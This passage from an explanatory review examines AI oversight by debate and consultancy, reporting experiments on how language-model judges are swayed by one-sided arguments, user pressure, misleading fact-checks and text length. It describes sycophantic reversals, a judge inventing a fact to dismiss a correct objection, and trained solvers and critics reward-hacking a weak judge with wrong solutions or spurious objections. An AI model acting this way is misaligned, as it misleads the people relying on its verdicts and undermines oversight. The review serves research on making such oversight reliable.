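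Another test suggests that the judges' checking is shallow. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers with no explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. When Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, rejections fell to 50.3%, although the box is not evidence for or against the answer.

### Questions the judges can answer alone

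JUPE also has 70 easy questions, each missed by at most one of the models used to screen the questions. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each, with persuasive arguments for it. The judges got 93.2% of these questions right when they answered them themselves, so this part of the benchmark comes closest to testing judges on questions they already know the answers to.

On the easy questions, the judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an argument and 77% with one, and 11 of the 14 judges did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered every question correctly when asked directly, lost 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, which answered 98.5% correctly, lost 7.2. The drop in percentage points is about half as large as on the main set, partly because the judges' accuracy without an argument was different. On the z scale, which adjusts for this, the drop is 0.23 on the easy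 questions and 0.34 on the main set, so the arguments had about two-thirds as much effect.

Before seeing any argument, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted 13.6% of the wrong answers to questions it could answer perfectly. Comparing its direct answers with its verdicts after an argument would wrongly attribute these mistakes to the argument too. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing the same task with and without the argument. But they didn't run the empty explanation on the easy questions, and because every proposed answer to those questions was wrong, d' and *c* can't be calculated from the results.

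### One message against eleven models

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss than seven points on questions just as easy. After a single message arguing for a wrong option, the average accuracy of their eleven models fell by 48.2 points on the 920 questions that all eleven had answered correctly.

Zhang and colleagues picked the wrong option that the models had found most plausible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages supporting it in four styles: only insisting that it is the answer, presenting a false reading of the image as a logical argument (for instance, that a flying bird has folded wings), claiming expertise, and using emotive language. Each model saw the image, the options, its own earlier answer and one message. For two of the models, accuracy stayed close to 100% with neutral text of the same length, so length explains little of the loss.

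| Model | Accuracy after bare insistence | After a logical argument | Average of four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8% | 19.2% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
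| All eleven models | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.7% |

Being able to answer the questions did not protect a model from persuasion. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly, about as many as GPT-4o, but it kept less than half as many of its correct answers under persuasion. On average, a logical argument did only seven points more damage than bare insistence, though it did far less damage than insistence to the two most resistant models and far more to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A capable model may resist an argument better because it can check the reasoning against the image, which it can't do with a bare assertion. It is hard to be sure, because every argument also ended by stating that the answer should be the wrong option and not the right one, so no argument was tested without a contradiction.

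Zhang and colleagues repeated the pressure for up to four rounds, but the first message caused most of the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy was 51.7% after one message and about 41% after four. The messages also lowered the models' confidence when they didn't change the answer. On the questions where InternVL3-8B kept its answer, it was more than 99% confident in 84.9% of cases at the start, but in only 38.8% after four rounds. The log-odds account predicts this for arguments too weak to change the answer.

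Some of the reversals are much harder to defend as sensible updating. Before the pressure, InternVL3-8B gave the wrong option a probability below 25% on nearly all of the questions it later got wrong. Afterwards, it gave that option its highest level of confidence on 28.7% of them. Going from 25% to 99% means multiplying the odds by about 300, which is justified only if the adviser is wrong about once in 300 questions.

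### The same argument from a user and in a comparison

In that experiment the false claims reached the model as a user's message. Developers train chat models to be helpful, and the models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much of the effect comes from this setting. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and collected cases in which two models disagreed. One model then received the other's answer and reasoning as an objection to its own answer. The objection was wrong in about half of the cases, because the first model had been right.

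The same model also saw the two answers side by side in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. In other conditions, Kim and Khashabi cut half of the objection's reasoning, kept only its answer, or replaced the objection with a short remark like one a user might make. The figures are averages over the eight models.

| How the opposing answer arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
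|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Formal objection, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal objection, half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal objection, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Informal remark on one point of difference | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

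The models abandoned 31% of their right answers when a text appeared in a comparison, and 45% when the same text appeared as a user's objection. The rate rose for seven of the eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, where it went from 43% to 80%. For GPT-4o mini it fell from 36% to 27%.

Two of the conditions gave the model no reason to choose C. A formal prompt that asked it to assess "Answer: C" alongside its earlier analysis overturned 16% of right answers, while the remark "The answer should be C." overturned 76%. A model could easily read the remark as an instruction and comply with it. If so, the new answer is weak evidence of which option the model finds more likely.

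In every condition the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they responded to the truth to some extent. Whether this raises accuracy overall depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. In the comparison, a wrong answer was 1.8 times as likely to change as a right one. By the break-even formula for lost and recovered answers, that helps a judge whose unaided accuracy is below about 64% and harms one above it. With "The answer should be C." the break-even point is only 55%. These rates come from questions on which models disagreed, which are harder than average, so a strong judge on easier material may do better. No condition repeated the question without an argument as a control, so every figure includes some losses that chance or the new prompt would have caused.

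### Challenging a verdict after the judge has given it

Dutta and Moharir (2026) did include that control in *Stability vs. Manipulability*. Their judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each picked the better chatbot response in 100 pairs. Repeating the prompt changed two of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, reporting that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons for one of the responses.

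When every challenge favoured the response that the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts flipped, and 74% flipped after the appeal to experts. A verdict is "correct" here if it matched the preference of human raters, which Dutta and Moharir had for 86 of the pairs. The judges abandoned 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their incorrect ones. They flipped on 43% of the pairs on which the two judges had initially agreed and on 75% of those on which they had disagreed, as one would expect if doubtful verdicts are easier to overturn. The judges' stated confidence did not help to identify the doubtful verdicts, since it was always between 70 and 100.

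Dutta and Moharir then ran a counterbalanced version, in which the challenge named one of the two responses regardless of which one the judge had chosen. Only 19.4% of verdicts flipped. Agreement with the human raters fell by 3.3 points after the appeal to experts and didn't fall after the other two challenges.

The 45% and the 3.3 points are not directly comparable, because the 45% is a harmful flip rate and leaves out the incorrect verdicts that the challenge corrected. Out of 100 verdicts, about 68 were correct at first. The judges changed 31 of these to incorrect and corrected 17 of the other 32, a net loss of about 13. The fair comparison for the 3.3 points is the 19.8-point fall in agreement after the appeal to experts in the first version.

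Much of the remaining gap comes from which verdicts were challenged. A challenger that always contradicts a judge with 68% accuracy argues for the worse response 68% of the time. Its argument has a weight of 32/68, which is less than one, so a judge that knew the challenger always contradicts it should become more confident in its verdict. A counterbalanced challenger supports the judge's choice about half of the time, so it attacks far fewer correct verdicts. If only the attacked verdicts could flip, and did so as often as before, we would expect about 24% of all verdicts to flip and accuracy to fall by about ten points after the appeal to experts.

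The observed figures are lower than that. After the counterbalanced challenges, 49.4% of the verdicts matched the response that the challenge named, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. If judges had flipped only towards the named response, the match would have risen to about 70%. Assuming that the neutral request changed no verdicts here either, about 9% of all verdicts moved to the named response and about 11% moved away from it, so some judges dropped a verdict that the challenger had supported. They may have reacted to the suggestion that somebody disagreed and paid little attention to which response the challenger preferred. This doesn't explain why challenges that opposed the judge succeeded about half the time in the first version and, by the same arithmetic, less than a fifth of the time in the second. Dutta and Moharir's design can't show whether that gap comes from a difference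 in wording or from a difference in the verdicts themselves.

The counterbalanced figure is the better guide for a judge in an oversight experiment, because the experimenter usually assigns the consultant's side without knowing what the judge thinks. The first version better estimates what could happen if an adviser learned the judge's verdict and tried to reverse it. Both figures come from two older models and from human preferences between chatbot responses, where a "correct" verdict is often a matter of taste.

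### How much comes from reasons, plausibility and contradiction

Contradicting a judge without giving an argument can cause the largest losses, but the effect depends heavily on how the contradiction is presented. It overturned 76% of right answers when it came as a user's remark and 16% when it came as material to assess. Judges in consultancy and debate normally read the arguments as material to assess, so the lower figure is closer to their situation, and some of those reversals will be due to chance.

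In that setting, objections that give reasons cause a larger loss than contradiction alone. In Kim and Khashabi's formal objections, the full reasoning raised the loss from 16% to 45%. A version with half of the sentences removed, and so missing many of the steps, still raised it to 34%, though a judge that followed the argument closely should have found that version much weaker. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that a short, fluent paragraph about the right image lowered the threshold for accepting right and wrong answers equally, and that neither threats nor flattery lowered it further. Most of the effect seems to come from text that looks like a reason for the particular answer.

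The soundness of the reasons also matters, but less. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 319 pairs of original and opposing arguments out of 25. When the tested model gave in, the opposing argument scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it kept its answer, its own argument scored 2.6 points higher. The difference is real, but the scores varied by about seven points from pair to pair, so quality predicts the outcome only loosely. Gemini is also a language model, so it may have given higher scores for the same fluency that persuaded the other models.

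The loss was seven points in JUPE and 48 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with this explanation. Both used questions about images that the models could answer. In JUPE, the judge assessed somebody else's answer and nobody told it that it had been wrong, whereas in the other experiment a user denied the model's own answer outright. The models also differ, and the newer ones in JUPE may be harder to sway. Even so, when a judge reads a weak adviser's one-sided case on a question it knows, it is more realistic to expect it to lose several points than half its answers. A stronger adviser with more than 100 words and freedom to choose which true facts to mention could well do more damage.

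## What changes when an opponent argues back

In a debate, an opponent makes the case for the other answer, so the judge doesn't have to imagine it. The opponent gives reasons for the right answer and can rebut the reasons for the wrong one, which should protect some correct answers that a one-sided case would overturn. But the judge also sees that the question is in dispute, which can weaken a correct belief.

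### Reasons, rebuttals and the signal of a dispute

A debate adds a term to the log-odds formula for a one-sided argument:

log-odds of the right answer after = log-odds before + log *w*(right) − log *w*(wrong)

The judge that is 95% sure of Jupiter has odds of 19 to 1. An argument for Mercury with a weight of 5 lowers its confidence to 79%. If the opponent's case for Jupiter has a weight of 4, the odds become 19 × 4/5 = 15.2 to 1, and the judge is 94% sure. A rebuttal instead reduces the weight of the argument for Mercury. Once the judge learns that 88 days is the length of Mercury's year, that weight falls to about 1, and the odds rise to 76 to 1. The formula treats the two cases as independent evidence, which is only roughly true when debaters answer each other.

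Learning that a question is disputed changes the first term, the judge's prior. Suppose the judge thinks that 90% of two-option questions are settled and 10% are contentious, and that it gets 99% of the settled ones and 60% of the contentious ones right. Before it hears any arguments, it is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 95% sure of its answer. Suppose also that informed people disagree about 5% of settled questions and 80% of contentious ones. When the judge hears two capable advisers disagree, the chance that the question is contentious rises from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 64%, and its confidence in its answer falls to 0.36 × 0.99 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 74%. The wrong side's arguments then need an advantage of only 3 to 1 to change its verdict, instead of 19 to 1.

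That would be sound reasoning if two astronomers really disagreed. In most debate experiments, though, the experimenter assigns the sides, so there is a dispute about every question, however settled. The disagreement is then not evidence, and the judge should stay at 95%. Dutta and Moharir's judges may have treated a staged dispute as evidence, since some of them dropped verdicts that the challenger had supported.

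### Both cases with and without rebuttals

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the value of hearing both sides from the value of rebuttal by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. They used 433 questions about short stories, which the judge could not read. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to persuade the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts. Each debater gave two speeches and could answer its opponent in the second.

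| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case, which is the wrong side half of the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, neither written with sight of the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance for each side to reply | 77% |

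Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but seven of those points came without either side answering the other. Judges were also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after debates with two. The remaining two points of the gap may not be due to rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Over training, the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more.

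Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect most of the gain from hearing both sides. A judge that sees one case has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept. With the best threshold, its accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where d' measures how well the judge tells correct cases from incorrect ones and Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. A judge that sees both cases only has to pick the better one, and its accuracy is Φ(d'/√2). An accuracy of 68% with one case implies a d' of 0.94, which gives 75% with two, the same as Arnesen and colleagues measured for double consultancy. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes a perfectly placed threshold and independent errors on the two cases. But it shows that a judge can gain seven percentage points without getting better at assessing an argument.

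When a judge compares two cases, it also no longer matters how readily the judge accepts any single answer. Cai and colleagues found that explanations made judges more willing to accept an answer, but this effect should largely cancel out if both answers come with one. Arnesen and colleagues saw a similar problem in GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time before they fine-tuned it.

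Rebuttal may have little effect because the rebuttals are weak. In one debate about why a family in a story is travelling, one side quotes a plan to build a community and the other quotes a grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading its quotation. The judge can't read the story and so can't tell which accusation is fair, and the two replies cancel out.

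These judges had only the transcript, so reasons were bound to matter a great deal to them. A judge that already knows the answer needs reasons less and might benefit more from a rebuttal of a misleading argument, but the evidence for that is also weak. Kenton and colleagues, whose tasks included questions that the judge could answer alone, found no significant difference in accuracy between one-round and three-round debates. A one-round debate in which both debaters write at the same time is effectively double consultancy. Accuracy also did not change significantly when the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round.

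### Judges told what to believe

The largest reported difference between consultancy and debate for judges that start out right comes from Carro and colleagues. Besides the unprimed judges, they tested judges whose system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, stated a general belief about the topic. Half of the judges received a true belief and half a false one. For the question about supersonic flights, the false belief was that such aircraft had never existed. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

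| Protocol | Told a true belief: before → after | Told a false belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |
| Debate | 91.41% → 93.43% | 13.13% → 8.08% |

With a consultant, judges that held the true belief lost 17 points of accuracy, and with a debate they gained two. If the consultant argued for the false statement in half of their sessions, it must have overturned at least a third of those judges' verdicts in those sessions. Judges that held the false belief fell from 13% to 8% with a debate. Averaged over both groups, accuracy changed little under either protocol (51.5% to 48% with a consultant, 52.27% to 50.75% with a debate).

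Having an opponent did not protect Claude Sonnet 4's own knowledge. Without an instructed belief, the model lost six points after the same kind of debate. An instruction differs from knowledge in several relevant ways. It stays in the prompt, so the judge can consult it again when giving its verdict. It also settles the specific question, because Carro and colleagues wrote the false general belief so that it implies the false specific statement. And a judge that scores 85% on its own and 13% when instructed to hold a false belief still knows the facts but is playing a part, so "correcting" it means getting it to stop.

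Carro and colleagues also required one debater to argue in line with the true general belief and the other with the false one, so every debate had a speaker who agreed with the judge's instructions. In consultancy, the only speaker agreed with those instructions about half of the time and otherwise contradicted them. That alone could explain why debate moved judges towards their instructed beliefs and consultancy moved them away. Judges also saw their earlier answers after a debate but not after a consultancy, which may have helped debate judges to stand firm.

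The effect of debate on GPT-5.2 depended on its instructions. It gained from debate when the prompt gave it no belief. With a false belief in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 16.67% to 5.56%, while the averages imply that with a true belief it rose from about 86% to 99%. The debate seems to have helped it follow its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.54% to 20.2% under a false belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash also improved, so the finding that debate fails to correct a false belief holds for two of the five commercial judges. All five did better after the debate when given a true belief.

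The small open models did worse whichever belief they received. Carro and colleagues also tried to set these models' beliefs by altering their internal activity, but even the most effective combination of methods produced the intended belief only 79% of the time. Depending on the method, judges with a true belief lost 11 to 19 points after a debate. So whether an opponent helps depends on the judge, even in the setting that most favours having one.

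### Debaters that choose their own side

An adviser in ordinary use argues for the answer it thinks is right. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues took the consultancy sessions they had already run and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. They called the result open consultancy. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, also argues for the model's own answer, and its opponent has to argue for the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images.

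With a consultant alone, judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they agreed with the protagonist less often, so they did much better when the protagonist was wrong and somewhat worse when it was right. They did worse because some judges that would have accepted a correct answer rejected it after hearing the case against it. Kenton and colleagues' design can't show whether the opposing arguments or the mere presence of an opponent swayed the judges.

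Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how often the protagonist is right. If that share is *a*, and an opponent costs the judge *x* points of accuracy when the protagonist is right and gains it *y* points when the protagonist is wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)·*y* − *a·x*

The opponent raises accuracy only if *y* is more than 5.25 (84/16) times *x* on the closed questions, 7.3 times on the extractive questions, and 2.4 times on the questions with images. The results follow this pattern fairly well. On extractive questions, open consultancy gave higher accuracy. On the other two kinds, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, while weaker judges did better with the consultant alone.

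So an opponent can lower average accuracy and still be worth having in training, where endorsing a wrong answer does the most harm. The size of the effect is uncertain because the questions the consultant got wrong were probably harder than average. Kenton and colleagues think this difficulty is why judges did worse against a consultant that chose a wrong answer than against one assigned a wrong answer to defend.

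### Judges that check what they read

Judges that reject good answers because they weigh the arguments badly may not improve if they reason before deciding. In one test, Kenton and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning before its verdict, and accuracy fell or did not change significantly. They suggest that a weak judge may follow its own poor reasoning and ignore the better reasoning in the debate. The test used models from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

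How a judge uses its reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons. Elasky and colleagues used an open form of debate in which a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic's disagreement is informative because the critic is free to agree, unlike an opponent who has to object. A judge that always agreed with a usually correct proposer would have high accuracy, so Elasky and colleagues scored macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

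They also used a questionnaire to review how the judge reached its verdict, for example whether it worked through the problem itself. The table's last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the claims.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
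| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge nearly always checked. It endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. In the other two pairs, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge had checked four in five of its correct verdicts without a critic, but checked fewer than a third with one. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated the critic's statement like testimony, summarizing it and weighing it against the proposer's.

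Less checking did not lower the scores of these two judges. Their critics spotted wrong solutions about as well as the judges did alone, so a judge that replaced its own assessment with the critic's would have scored about the same on average. It could still have changed many individual verdicts, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, like the hypothetical Judge B. This is a guess, because Elasky and colleagues don't count lost and recovered verdicts.

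The larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain from debate depends partly on the prompt, and shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt because the judge did better in consultancy. The original prompt had encouraged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many more right solutions without catching many more wrong ones. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of checking from that of general ability, since the judges that checked were mostly the more capable ones. Adding a second, independent consultant for the same side did not close the gap to debate for the larger Qwen pair.

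*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes two verdicts in detail. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node is a child of the root, because the root's subtree then has *n* nodes and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have one each. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without the critic, the judge re-ran the sample cases, found nothing wrong and accepted the solution. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. It rejected the solution because the program treats that total as possible, although the minimum is 5.

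In the second case, the gpt-oss judge did not check a correct objection. The proposer's program computed the right formula for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed at *n* = 0, and the critic said so. To test this, the judge only had to follow the program once with *n* = 0. The program's loop never runs in that case, so the variable *m* stays at its starting value of 1 and the program prints 4, which is wrong. The judge instead wrote a table of test cases in which the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special rule that the code does not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence and accepted the program.

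The second verdict looks careful because it includes a table of checks, and a reader who did not compare it with the code would probably count it as verified. Elasky and colleagues don't report what the judge would have decided without the debate, so the verdict is not evidence that the debate turned a right answer into a wrong one. But it shows that a judge can still decide wrongly when the transcript contains the right argument, if it replaces that argument with a fact it made up.

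### Fact-checks that misled the judge

A judge that can't check claims itself might do better with a tool that can. An April 2026 experiment tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Both could read a page-long description of the world, but the judge could read only the transcript. It could ask another copy of the model, the oracle, whether the description supported a particular claim, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter ran three debates per question, 318 in total, and let judges of two sizes ask the oracle different numbers of questions.

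| Judge's wrong verdicts | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

The 70B judge was wrong in six of the 318 debates when it had no fact-checks and in about 30 when it had two. The rise is too large to be chance, although the three debates on each question are not fully independent. For the 8B judge, only the increase at two fact-checks is clearly larger than chance would produce. The figure for 20 fact-checks comes from just 39 debates, but it suggests that a judge regains its accuracy when it can check nearly everything.

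The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without asking the oracle questions but got wrong when it asked them. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a false alarm, in which the oracle wrongly rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

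About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and the oracle confirmed it. The judge then concluded that this debater had the better case, although the check hadn't shown that the claim was relevant to the question. In the planet example, the judge would ask whether Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days, get the answer "yes" and choose Mercury.

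These judges gave too much weight to a few pieces of evidence and so lost a correct reading of the arguments as a whole. They had no correct prior to lose, because they knew nothing about the invented worlds. Both judges are also older, fairly weak models. A stronger one may choose better questions, though a false alarm from the oracle could still mislead it.

### More persuasive debaters and trained critics

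Khan and colleagues found that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which is surprising if debaters can mislead a judge. They made 20 debaters of differing skill from four models, partly by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They measured how often each debater won in a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. Skill helped debaters on both sides, but it helped the one with the right answer more. In terms of the formula, log *w*(right) grew faster than log *w*(wrong).

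In consultancy the judge has no opposing argument to compare, and more persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy. In debate, the right answer also kept its advantage when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were the judges. These results are the best evidence that an opponent changes how persuasive skill affects a judge, but they come from the hidden-story questions and rely on the tool that verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. On questions with no hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found that the right answer was usually easier to argue for, but the advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and accuracy barely rose.

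Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments is mild pressure compared with training, where a debater can learn over thousands of attempts what a particular judge falls for. Arnesen and colleagues found that training their debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while training consultants did not improve it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a much stronger model on hard mathematics problems. It learned to play both a solver and a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided the reward and did not change during training.

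Without a critic, the solver learned to win over the judge with wrong solutions, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start. The solver reached 74.7% accuracy and kept it, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver rewarded for truly correct answers. But the critic protected the judge under strong pressure only after the researchers had restricted it. In early runs with no limit on the length of its criticism, the critic learned to exploit the judge and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. The researchers think debate training will produce this result unless something restrains the players. Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also got critics that won through spurious objections.

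The critic's objections also became less informative. The critic was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because only objections earned a reward. A judge that had learned to treat an objection as a sign of a real error, as Elasky and colleagues' judges could, would then wrongly reject correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic turned mostly to confident but baseless accusations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver rebut the critic made this weak judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, but it made no difference to the stronger judge.

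A truthful critic may also struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for judging each solution correctly itself, based on the true answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

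## Long and irrelevant text as a cause of error

A debate gives the judge about twice as much to read as a one-sided case, and a critic with no word limit can write far more. If extra text alone makes a judge lose track of what it knows, some of its errors have nothing to do with how convincing the arguments were. Cutting a debate to a third of its length made no measurable difference, but tripling the length of a mathematics prompt lowered one model's accuracy by 42 points. Part of this apparent conflict disappears when different kinds of length are distinguished.

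### What a longer transcript does to a judge

The simplest kind of length is the total number of tokens. A language model produces each word by taking a weighted average over everything in its prompt, a step called attention, and the weights add up to one. More text leaves less weight for the passage that matters. Suppose the decisive passage has 20 tokens and each gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. With *n* other tokens in the prompt, the passage gets

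share of attention = 2,000 / (2,000 + *n*)

which is 63% for 1,200 other tokens, 15% for 11,000 and 4% for 50,000. A real model takes many such averages, and training can make the ratio much larger than 100, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Irrelevant content can cause errors even in a short transcript. A paragraph about Mercury's craters gives the judge something to reason about that has no bearing on the length of Mercury's day. If irrelevance rather than length is the problem, one page about craters should cause more errors than five pages of measurements of Jupiter's rotation.

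Distance is the amount of text between the question and the verdict. If a judge reads the question first, it may then read thousands of tokens about orbits and years before deciding, and end up answering which planet has the shorter year instead of the original question. Repeating the question just before the verdict should prevent this error, but it would do little to stop irrelevant details about craters from distracting the judge.

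Repeated exposure to a claim can change the verdict if the judge counts each repetition as new evidence. If a judge is 95% sure that the answer is Jupiter, the odds for Jupiter are 19 to 1. One argument of weight 5 for Mercury reduces them to 3.8 to 1. If the debater repeats the argument and the judge counts it again, the odds fall to 0.76 to 1 and the verdict flips to Mercury. This kind of repetition is a form of persuasion, since it pushes the judge towards the answer the text supports.

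The other three kinds should pull accuracy towards chance. Suppose a judge with accuracy *a* loses the thread on a share *q* of two-option questions and guesses:

accuracy after = (1 − *q*)·*a* + *q*/2

If a judge answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly on its own, but long text makes it lose track and guess on a fifth of them, its accuracy falls to 82%, whichever answer the text supports. A persuasive consultant could produce the same average, with the judge scoring 96% when the consultant argues for the right answer and 68% when it argues for the wrong one. Experimenters have to report the two cases separately to tell distraction from persuasion.

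Distraction also shouldn't push a judge's accuracy below the level of guessing. In the experiment by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, which used four-option questions, GPT-4o mini kept 16% of its correct answers after one misleading message. Guessing would have given 25%, so distraction can't explain that result. This limit is only approximate, because a confused judge may fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer argument, instead of guessing evenly.

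### Shorter debates and single critiques

When Kenton and colleagues cut debates and consultancies from three rounds to one, accuracy did not change significantly. Each debater could write at most 150 words per round, so a three-round debate had at most 900 words, or roughly 1,200 tokens, and a one-round debate had at most 300 words.

This experiment is a weak test of length. Removing two rounds also removes the rebuttals, so a small harm from the extra text could cancel a small benefit from the rebuttals. The experiment could also miss a modest effect. With 640 closed questions and accuracy near 75%, the difference between two separate runs has a margin of error of almost five percentage points, though using the same questions in both runs narrows it.

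Two other results from the same study suggest that more text does little harm when it is useful. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it read the article itself, although the articles in one of the three tasks run to about 5,000 tokens, several times the length of a debate. Adding up to six worked examples to the judge's prompt brought no significant improvement, but Kenton and colleagues don't mention a decline. Of the 24 wrong verdicts they read closely, they attributed only two to inattention. In both, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on part of the question and neglect the rest, so the errors favoured one side rather than being random.

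Elasky and colleagues compared their full debates with a short version in which the judge sees only the problem, the solution and the critic's first speech. For the three pairs of models in which debate beat consultancy, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and its scores were statistically indistinguishable. The later speeches therefore changed at most 6% of the verdicts, and some of those would have changed by chance.

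In the two pairs that didn't gain from debate, the judges checked the claims less often when they had less to read. The gpt-oss judge checked the claims in 31% of its correct verdicts after a full debate, but in 16% after a single critique. For the small Qwen judge, the share fell from 53% to 25%. If later speeches had mainly distracted these judges, we would expect the opposite. The later speeches may have reminded the judges that a claim was in dispute. The figures cover only correct verdicts, though, so they don't show how often a judge checked and still got the answer wrong.

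### Neutral paragraphs in place of misleading ones

Removing speeches changes the arguments as well as the length, so the cleaner method is to keep the length and replace the arguments. Zhang, Ding and colleagues did this for two of their eleven models, using the image questions that every model had answered correctly. In one condition, the model received a new misleading paragraph in each of four rounds. In another, it received neutral paragraphs of the same length, with generic comments that favoured no option. In a third, only the first paragraph was misleading and the rest were neutral.

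| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, round 1 | Round 4 | GPT-4o, round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paragraph every round | 97.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| One misleading paragraph, then neutral ones | 64.3% | 61.5% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
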